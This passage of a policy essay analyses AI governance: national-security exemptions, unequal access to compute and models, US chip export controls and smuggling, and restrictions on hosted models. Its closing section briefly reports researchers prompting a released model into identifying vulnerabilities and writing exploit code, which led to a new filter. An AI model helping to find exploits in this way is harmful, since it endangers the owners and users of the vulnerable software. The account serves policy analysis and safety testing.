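3. Other governments notice.
4. Governments that notice are less willing to adopt the norms.
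5. Therefore the exemptions weaken the promotion of the norms.

The first premise is plausible, and more so for intelligence agencies than for companies. The EU can discipline a software company through access to its market, but no foreign market has that power over an intelligence service. The treaties also mostly exempt intelligence services, so norms for them depend more on the example governments set. Biden's officials evidently accepted the premise. One sentence of their NSM-25 covers both safeguards on the government's own AI and the steering of global norms, and their framework required senior approval for uses that could "significantly affect international norms of behavior".

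The second premise is true of the European texts but too simple as a general claim. European agencies are still subject to human-rights courts, and from 2024 to 2026 the United States had more detailed AI rules for its security agencies than most countries. The United States has since moved closer to what the premise describes.

Anyone can read a national security exemption, but an agency's conduct usually stays hidden until someone leaks it. Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore argued in *The End of Hypocrisy* (2013) that the United States had long benefited from preaching rules it did not always follow, and that leakers such as Edward Snowden were making this harder. Snowden had revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency that year. Brazil and Germany, whose leaders had been among the agency's targets, responded by sponsoring a UN resolution on privacy in the digital age, which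 the General Assembly adopted without a vote. American hypocrisy therefore damaged the country's position but also gave the privacy norm new supporters.

The fourth premise is the weakest. In *Breaking the Ban?* (2019), Averell Schmidt and Kathryn Sikkink studied what happened to the norm against torture after the United States tortured terrorism suspects and reinterpreted the law to permit it. They found no effect on worldwide human-rights trends. The harm was concentrated in countries that had helped with the American programme, especially those with weak legal protections at home. For AI, this suggests looking at the agencies that share intelligence and software with the United States rather than at world opinion.

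Other research suggests that governments care as much about who is criticizing them as about the critic's own record. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten examined the UN's regular reviews of each country's human-rights record in *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018), and found that governments accept criticism more readily from strategic partners. Openness about violations may matter too. In psychological experiments, Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2017) found that people dislike hypocrites mainly for giving a false impression of virtue, and are much more forgiving of those who admit to doing what they condemn. Diplomats may not react as experimental subjects do, but a published exemption probably damages a government's credibility less than a secret violation.

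The national security exemption probably also helped the Council of Europe convention cover more welfare offices and police forces, because some signatories would not have signed without it.

The conclusion therefore holds only in a narrower form. Exemptions make a government less persuasive and give its closest security partners an excuse, but they need not stop a norm from spreading. Inconsistency does a government more harm when the governments that notice it can withhold something it wants. In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's highest court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to American companies, largely because of American surveillance. In October 2022, President Biden responded by ordering intelligence agencies to limit their interception of communications to what was necessary and proportionate, with safeguards for people of any nationality and a way for Europeans to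 complain.

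## What equitable access means and how unequal access is

Neither Biden's 2024 memorandum nor UN resolution 78/265 sets a target for equitable access, so a government could claim almost anything as a success, from a free chatbot to a national data centre.

### Five kinds of access

Countries can share at least five things, and having one does not guarantee the others.

| Kind of access | What it lets a country do | What the country may still lack |
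|---|---|---|
| Compute | train or run models on its own territory | control over the data centre, if a foreign company owns it |
| Use of models | put questions to a model that runs abroad | any say over the price, or over whether the service continues |
| Weights | run and modify a model itself | enough chips to run it well |
| Skills and data | fit models to its own languages and needs | compute, and the means to keep its experts |
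| Economic benefits | earn more, or provide better public services | a share of the profits that go to the technology's owners |

Influence over international rules is a sixth, and a country full of AI users can have none.

The United States has more AI compute than any other country, but a smaller share of its people use AI than in some other countries. In January 2026, Microsoft estimated that 28% of working-age Americans had used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025, compared with 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore. Microsoft based these estimates on data collected by its own products, adjusted for each country's devices and internet access, so the large gaps between countries are more reliable than the exact figures.

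The weights of open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, are easy to obtain. The largest versions need expensive chips, but small models can run on a phone. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes Nuru, an offline phone app that diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers did.

India had about 50,000 of the world's leading AI researchers and inventors in 2025, second only to the United States, not counting China, for which data are missing. But according to the World Bank, about 200 more of them left India than arrived each month between 2011 and 2024, while the United States gained nearly as many. Indian universities are in effect training part of the American AI workforce.

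People who own none of the technology can also benefit from it. In the Indian state of Telangana, some farmers saved as much as $560 each by acting on AI weather forecasts. But a country can supply the industry and earn little from it. In 2025, the Democratic Republic of Congo mined about half of the world's tantalum, a metal used in advanced chips. Kenyan gig workers who labelled training data for frontier models earned as little as $1.32 an hour in 2023, when the minimum wage was about $1.20.

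### Four standards of fairness

Compute is the hardest of the five to share because a chip doing one country's work cannot do another's at the same time, whereas any number of countries can copy the same model weights. Suppose country A has 10 million people and 900 units of compute, and country B has 90 million people and 100 units. A has 90 units per million people and B has about 1.1, so A has 81 times as much compute per person.

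People who call this unfair may have different standards in mind:

1. **Equal shares per person.** Everyone gets the same amount, so A should have 100 units and B 900.
2. **A sufficient minimum for all.** Everyone gets enough, and inequality above that level does not matter in itself. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended this view for money in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). If "enough" means 5 units per million people, A needs 50 units and B needs 450, which leaves 500 to allot by some other rule.
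3. **Priority to the worst off.** A benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, so the next unit should usually go to B.
4. **Equal opportunity to buy.** Buyers in both countries face the same prices and terms, and each country gets what it can pay for.

The minimum allows a lot of inequality. If A's companies buy all 500 remaining units, A ends up with 550 and B with 450, and the average person in A still has 11 times as much as the average person in B. If the 500 are divided by population instead, the result is the same as under equal shares.

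Priority to the worst off also gives the same result as equal shares if compute is all that matters and both countries can use it equally well. The results differ when B can't use its share. Suppose B's electricity grid can power only 400 units. Strict equality would then limit A to B's level of 4.4 units per million people, or 44 units in total, and leave about 556 units idle. The priority rule would give B its 400 and let A use the other 600, because idle chips help nobody in B. Derek Parfit, who named the priority view, used the term "levelling down" for the objection that strict equality can make some people worse off without helping anyone. B would also fall short of the minimum of 450, and more chips would not help until it had more power stations.

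Equal opportunity to buy does not specify how many chips A and B should each have. Under this standard, the original split of 900 and 100 would be fair if B's buyers could have bought more chips at the price A paid, even if hardly anyone in B could afford them. But a ban on selling chips to B would be unfair, however many B already had.

Governments rarely say which standard of equitable access they support. China's claim that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI is closest to equal opportunity, since removing barriers would satisfy it. The World Bank's advice to poorer countries focuses on electricity, connectivity and useful tools, which is closer to a minimum standard. No major government proposes equal shares of compute, which in the example would require A to give up eight-ninths of its compute.

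None of these divisions accounts for the benefits compute can bring to people outside the country that hosts it. If A's companies train models on their 900 units and sell access to the models cheaply in B, people in B may be better off than they would be with more chips and worse models.

### Where the compute is

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) counted the countries with AI data centres in *AI Compute Sovereignty*. They searched the customer websites of nine leading cloud companies, which rent out computing power, for *cloud regions* (clusters of large data centres) that offer AI chips. They found 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips good enough to train models. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives 32 countries instead of 33,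 but on either count more than 150 countries had no region with AI chips.

American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Hawkins and her colleagues therefore distinguish three levels of control: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, who owns the data centres, and who makes the chips. A country can have plenty of compute on its territory but depend on foreign companies for both the data centres and the chips. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* and likewise concluded that having data centres on its territory does not guarantee a country's sovereignty if foreigners run them.

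The count shows where customers can rent AI chips but not how many chips are there, so a country with one small region counts as much as the United States. It also leaves out government supercomputers and the private clusters where some companies train their models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, gives a better idea of how concentrated the largest facilities are, reporting that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

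The OECD has since built a more detailed version of the count. OECD's *AI compute* describes software that queries seven cloud companies' systems and grades each location by whether its best chip can train models, only adapt them, only run them, or do none of these. The grades still do not show how many chips a location has, since one top chip earns the same grade as 10,000. An earlier pilot, described in OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies in 2023. It counted all cloud regions, including many without AI chips, so the drop from 39 to 33 does not mean that six countries lost their AI data centres.

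The 2025 figures are probably a little out of date. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) found that six big cloud companies increased their number of cloud regions by 7% in 2025, almost double the pace of 2024, with two new regions each in Mexico and Indonesia. According to the World Bank, developing countries now attract about 40% of new foreign investment projects in data centres, though that share doesn't account for the size of the projects, and the profits may go abroad.

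### Who uses AI and what it costs

AI use has spread faster than compute. More than half of the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 were in developing countries. But those countries have about four-fifths of the world's people, so their share of users could still be well below their share of the population.

The World Bank's figures for ChatGPT alone show a steep gap by income.

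| Country group | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025 |
|---|---|
| High-income | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% |
| Low-income | 0.7% |

These percentages are shares of internet users, so they make access in the poorest countries look higher than it is. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. Multiplying that by the share of internet users there who use ChatGPT gives about two ChatGPT users per thousand people. The percentages also understate the use of AI assistants overall, because they count only ChatGPT users. This matters most in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT.

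AI use looks much more equal among businesses. In a 2026 World Bank survey, about a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But the survey covered only registered firms with at least five workers, and none of the six countries is low-income. In poorer countries more than half of workers are self-employed, so the survey missed most of the businesses where people there earn a living.

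The cost depends on how good a model people want. Processing a million *tokens* (fragments of text) with a model about as good as the original ChatGPT cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later. At the lower price, someone who used 10,000 tokens a day would pay about 26 cents a year. The same text can cost more in some languages because it breaks into more tokens. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found differences of up to 15 times in 2023, though newer models have reduced them.

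A standard subscription to a leading chatbot has usually cost about $20 a month, or $240 a year. The World Bank classes a country as low-income if its average income is below roughly $1,100 a year, so a subscription there would take more than a fifth of the average income. In the United States it takes about 0.3%. Companies also offer free versions and some cheaper local plans. In 2025 OpenAI introduced one in India for less than $5 a month, which is still about 2% of the average income there. None of these prices includes the phone, the connection or the electricity. As of 2024, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet access, so a cheaper subscription would make little difference to those schools.

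### Build or buy

Poorer countries can pay for their own compute and models or use what others have built. The World Bank recommends that most of them "adopt" existing tools and "adapt" them to local conditions, and leave building frontier models for later, if ever.

The most immediate objection to building is the cost, which Grigorian (2026) raises in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, written for the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington. Public debt is already high in much of the developing world, so governments have little money for costly AI industrial policies, and they often measure the full cost of such policies badly. For example, India has promised foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047, and nobody can know today how much revenue it will give up. Grigorian thinks governments would do better to improve governance and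 make it easier for businesses to use AI productively.

Sirimanne and Tesfachew's *How developing countries can make the most of AI* also favours using existing frontier models, and points out that wages and debt service take up to 80% of public spending in many developing countries. A national data centre has to compete for the remaining money with schools, clinics and the power lines it would need. Meanwhile, the biggest American AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output.

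Some governments hope their cheap electricity will let them pay for data centres by selling compute abroad. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models this trade for 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12–20% between them, because most of the cost is hardware, which sells at world prices. A buyer's doubts about a country's data laws or political stability can easily outweigh a saving of that size.

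India is the most prominent example of the opposite approach. In 2024 its government budgeted about $1.25 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, which offers start-ups and researchers cheap compute and supports Indian models. When the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced in January 2025 that India would build its own language models, he stressed India's languages and culture. UN Secretary-General Guterres took a similar view of developing countries in general, saying in Shanghai in July 2026 that they should have the tools to build AI with their own data, languages and expertise (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026).

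AI models need local knowledge. In Nigeria, a medical AI tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. But this is a better argument for adapting existing models than for building new ones from scratch. SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, sometimes outperforms the largest global models in those languages, and the World Bank lists it among the cheaper projects that built on existing open models. Even so, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counted 21 national projects in June 2026 that were training models below the frontier from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

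A stronger argument for national capacity is that cheap access may not last. The World Bank concedes this, even though it recommends relying on foreign models. The share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, a few integrated companies could lock in their customers, and a foreign government could cut off supplies. A hospital that depends on one foreign model would then have to replace it quickly, and every good alternative might come from the same country.

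A national data centre only partly solves this problem. CNAS points out that a country that builds one to escape American cloud companies is still exposed to another layer of American technology. No country can be fully independent. Even the United States relies on factories in Taiwan for its best chips, and those factories rely on machines that only one Dutch company makes. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* adds that a country can lose sovereignty by failing to adopt AI, which is a risk if it waits for a national model.

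Access to AI does not guarantee a share of the profits. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, imagines a future in which machines do most valuable work and argues that "whoever owns the robots gets rich", so poor countries should help their firms acquire as many productive machines as possible. In that future, a country that rented all its AI from abroad could have plenty of access and little income. But a factory in Ghana can own robots that run on a foreign model, so this argument supports investing in firms more than building a national chatbot. In the nearer term, the World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in rich countries as in developing ones, and attributes about two-thirds of the gap to wider adoption in rich countries. If that is right, getting more people to use existing models would help poorer countries more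 than owning new ones.

Whether a country should build its own AI models probably depends on the country. India has the researchers and a large enough market to make some national models worthwhile, though its budget is modest for a country of 1.4 billion people. For Malawi or Niger, a frontier model would be a poor use of public money while so many people lack electricity. The World Bank suggests a compromise that suits many countries in between, which is to run open-weight models in data centres shared by several neighbours. This is also a fairly cheap way to protect against a foreign supplier cutting off access, though the country would still need a supply of chips.

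## Limiting exports of AI chips to prevent misuse

A country needs chips to run its own AI models, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones. American export law applies to those chips even when they are made in Taiwan, so the US government can restrict who buys them. Since October 2022 it has used this power mainly against China. These export controls are *access restrictions*, rules that keep chips or models from some foreign users to prevent misuse.

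The general argument for access restrictions has four premises:

1. Advanced AI makes grave misuse possible.
2. People who want to misuse it need scarce inputs.
3. Restricting those inputs keeps them out of the wrong hands.
4. Everyone else loses less than the world gains in safety.

### Who needs thousands of chips

The US government argued for the first premise in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The bureau warned that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks, and assist human-rights violations "such as through mass surveillance". It was thus concerned about misuse by governments as well as by others. The equivalent list in its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)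 covers weapons, disinformation, cyber-espionage and the theft of algorithms, but not surveillance.

These dangers differ in how many chips they require. A terrorist group can download an open-weight model and run it on one server with eight chips, and no export rule that allows ordinary trade will reliably stop a shipment that small. Someone who misuses a chatbot over the internet needs no chips. A company that trains a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips working together for months. An intelligence service also needs a great many to run thousands of AI agents that look for software flaws at the same time.

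The claim about scarce inputs holds for hostile states and large companies but mostly fails for terrorists and criminals. Chip controls can still affect small groups indirectly. If a Chinese company trains a dangerous model and publishes the weights, anyone can use it, and a chip shortage may delay such a release.

### The Diffusion Rule

Biden's early controls covered China and then a few dozen other countries, which left many places where a Chinese buyer could look for chips. On 15 January 2025, in its last week, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to anywhere in the world, then relaxed the requirement by country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's guide, sets out three groups:

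- **The United States and 18 allies**, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified how they would use them.
- **China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes.** Officials would normally refuse a licence. This group also contained some very poor countries, such as Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo.
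- **Everyone else**, roughly 150 countries from India and Poland to Malawi. The rule capped how much computing power each could import from 2025 to 2027.

The rule set the cap in *total processing performance*, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of calculations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion calculations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The cap for each country was 790 million TPP, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count against the cap.

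A buyer in a middle-group country had four ways to get advanced chips:

1. **Place a small order.** Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, provided the chips came directly from the exporter. These did not count towards the cap.
2. **Use the country's cap.** The exporter applied for a licence, which officials would normally grant until the country had used up its 790 million, and refuse after that. A government could double the cap by giving Washington certain assurances.
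3. **Become a *national validated end user*.** A company that met strict security conditions got its own allowance in each country, which rose to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.
4. **Rent from a *universal validated end user*.** These were vetted companies from the United States and the 18 allies. They could put up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and 25% in all of them together. American ones had to keep at least half at home.

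The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips for validated companies did not count towards a country's cap. The cap therefore limited only how many chips a country could have outside the control of companies that the US government had vetted.

### What the cap meant for Malaysia

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that Malaysia would suffer most. The country had about 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2023, and analysts projected about 3,500 by 2027, almost half of it suited to the best AI chips. An H100 uses very roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A full cap of 50,000 H100s would therefore have drawn about 75 megawatts, or about 4% of the capacity Malaysia was preparing for AI.

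Validated companies could have filled much of the rest. A single Malaysian firm with national status could have used nearly 500 megawatts by the end of 2027, but it would have needed approval from four American departments and had to show that it was cutting ties to Chinese suppliers. Data-centre builders borrow heavily and have to make loan payments while they wait for approval, so CSIS expected many of them to lease their buildings to American cloud companies that already had it. Malaysia would then have had little control over the many chips on its territory.

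CSIS also objects that the cap would allow fewer chips as they improve, because 50,000 H100s have the same TPP as about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the newer chips would do the same total work by this measure, so the country would not lose any computing power. It would still fall behind American companies, which faced no such limit at home and kept buying chips.

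The cap was also the same for every country, whatever its population. It came to about 5,500 H100s per million people in Switzerland and about 34 per million in India. None of the usual standards of fairness supports that ratio. For the poorest countries, however, the cap would hardly have mattered. CSIS puts the price of 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion, around a tenth of Malawi's annual GDP.

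### Rescission and a gap of eighteen months

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". According to PBS NewsHour's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025), the technology industry and foreign governments had complained about the rule.

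Nvidia, which sells the chips, had opposed the AI diffusion rule. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) asked the administration to keep and strengthen it, citing smuggling. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule but took eighteen months to produce one. In the meantime, exporters were unsure which parts of the old controls still applied. Quartz (2026) described concerns that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that any company with a Chinese parent needed a licence wherever it was located, and that this requirement predated the Diffusion Rule.

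Trump loosened the controls on direct sales to China. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 let officials consider licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them. The rule capped shipments of a chip to China at half of what its maker sold in the United States. The H200's processing performance is almost ten times the threshold for export controls, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

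### The rule of November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026 and addresses a practice that the earlier controls mostly did not cover. A Chinese laboratory that could not import the best chips could rent them in a Malaysian data centre and train its model over the internet. Renting is not an export, because the chip never moves, so BIS applied the licence requirement to the chip itself, depending on whom the data centre serves.

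Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Significant means more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese laboratory, its operator needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

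The rule has officials decide each application on its merits instead of banning these services, and it exempts systems that recommend products or videos. That exemption may be hard to police because the same chips can recommend videos and train language models, and ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, does both.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. Exporters that file reports can therefore supply a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but they need one to supply a Malaysian competitor.

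The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will have to enforce a rule that it did not write. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. In Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says they had never seen this happen before.

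The effect on Chinese laboratories depends on how many licences BIS grants. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, one of the leading laboratories, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access altogether.

The threshold leaves room for smaller projects. DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, reported that the final training of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market. Training it on 760 of those chips would be possible but would take about five months. V3 dates from December 2024, though, and developers now use much more compute for their best models. A laboratory could also rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected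 sites, which would not help much with one large training run but would work for experiments or for answering users' questions.

Congress may go further. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to chips directly instead of through chip sales. On 3 December 2026, lawmakers were still considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). A statute would be harder to abandon than the Diffusion Rule, which a new administration dropped in four months.

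### Four ways round the controls

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, perhaps 6,000 chips. Although these quantities are large for one laboratory, they are small for a country. CSIS cited a projection that American companies would install 14.3 million AI chips in the United States by the end of 2025, about a hundred times CNAS's central estimate.

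Renting chips remotely may have mattered more than smuggling them, and it was mostly legal. In early 2025, analysts expected ByteDance alone to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that capacity could support about 400,000 H100s, although leasing the space does not mean the chips will be installed. The potential scale of renting is the best reason to think that the November rule could have a real effect.

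The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If so, a laboratory with a quarter of its rival's compute can match the rival's current model in about sixteen months. By then the rival will have advanced too, because it can also use the better methods. Efficiency gains therefore do little to close the gap between leader and follower, but they undermine any attempt to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach permanently.

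**Domestic substitutes.** DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip at the time, performed 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Quantity is a bigger problem for China than quality. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an average of estimates that puts Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. The January rule could let Nvidia sell China about 900,000 H200s, more than twice Huawei's estimated output.

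Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. White House officials reportedly concluded that one of its systems, which links 384 chips, performed as well as an Nvidia system with 72. The House Select Committee on China (2025) disputed that Huawei's technology rivals Nvidia's. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from a think tank that is sceptical of the controls, argues that China isn't short of compute. It estimates that China has a quarter of the world's capacity, against 44% for the United States, and a surplus of both computing power and electricity. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with Carnegie's finding that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters are American, unless many Chinese data centres have older chips. A surplus also doesn't explain why Chinese companies rented computing power in Malaysia.

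Chinese models have nonetheless stayed close to American ones. Epoch AI put the average gap since 2023 at about seven months. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, so its size does not prove, as critics claim, that they have failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not a lack of money, and he had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. The controls have probably delayed Chinese laboratories by months rather than years. They probably also limit how many large models those laboratories can train and how many people can use them.

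A delay of a few months has some value for preventing misuse, but only if someone uses the time to fix vulnerabilities. If American developers discover that their models can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals have until a comparable open-weight model appears to fix those flaws, and export controls do nothing to speed up that work.

### The cost to other countries

Defenders of chip controls often argue that the controls affect few countries. When Biden published the Diffusion Rule, more than three-quarters of AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and the 18 allies, and most other countries were never going to buy 50,000 H100s. CSIS answered that "you were never going to win anyway" is very different from "you are not allowed to try", and predicted that countries in the rule's middle group would look for alternatives, including Chinese open-weight models. The Diplomat's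 *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) likewise warned of a "two-tiered world order" and suggested that the rule might achieve the opposite of what Biden intended. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before anyone could test these predictions.

The reply is stronger for the controls of November 2026, because Kenya, Nigeria and India can again import chips for their own use without a licence. But Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan, Egypt and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which together have nearly a billion people, all need licences. These can be granted, but the process involves delay and legal fees, which are harder on a small firm than on Microsoft. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion, so a government may have to police its data centres on Washington's behalf. Singapore was reviewing the rule the day after its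 release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

Some of what these countries stand to lose is income from foreign tenants rather than access to compute for their own people. When ByteDance rents chips in Malaysia, Malaysia gets construction jobs, rent and tax revenue, but a Malaysian university gets no compute. If Chinese tenants leave, renting chips might even become cheaper for local customers. The remote-access part of the rule is therefore easier to defend as fair than the Diffusion Rule was, because it depends on who uses the chips and does not restrict most countries.

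The licence requirement for the five named countries is harder to defend, because it burdens local buyers who have no connection with China and exempts American ones. In one respect it is even stricter than Biden's Diffusion Rule. BIS removed most of that rule's licence exceptions, apparently including the one for small orders, so a university in Jakarta that wants 50 H100s now needs a licence it would not have needed before. The old exemption did carry a risk, since thirty front companies ordering 1,700 chips each could have moved 51,000 to China in a year. An exemption for orders of up to 100 chips would still cover the university, but a smuggler would need 510 front companies to move the same number.

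## Limiting foreign access to the most capable models

A university in Jakarta that needs a licence to import chips can still use American models over the internet. Most of the best models are *hosted*, meaning they run on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Customers send requests and get answers without receiving the model's weights.

A chip exporter can control access only before shipment. After that, the buyer can run almost anything on the chip, and the US government cannot switch it off. The supplier of a hosted model, by contrast, can change who has access at any time. It can start with a few trusted customers and add others later, which developers call *staged release*. In April 2026, for example, Amazon's cloud business offered one Anthropic model only in Northern Virginia and only to organisations on an allow-list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers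 Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). The supplier can also watch for misuse and end the service immediately.

Some barred users still get hosted access, because a customer with a valid account can resell it. Companies also build models into other software, so their staff may use a model without knowing it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that an American company complying with a ban on foreign users might have to control its foreign employees' accounts and every internal tool that passes prompts or code to the model.

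### From a limited release to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and some other organisations so that they could check their own products first (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Britain's AISI also tested the model that month.

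On 2 June President Trump ordered officials to set up a review of such models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, works like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other trusted partners.
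3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary, and Trump said that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance". He also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order has no equivalent provision for hospitals abroad.

A week later, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked most hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

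At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for all customers, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not give details of the danger.

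The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but the company acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

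The table shows who could use which model. The second and last rows are based on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page with a short history of the series.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: Glasswing's first partners |
| Before 9 June | Mythos Preview: about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: a small number of Glasswing partners |
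| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: no customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5: some US organisations. Fable 5: still no customers |
| 1 July | Fable 5: the public worldwide. Mythos 5: some US organisations, with talks continuing about foreign partners |
| By December | Mythos 5.2: security teams and life scientists whom Anthropic has vetted |

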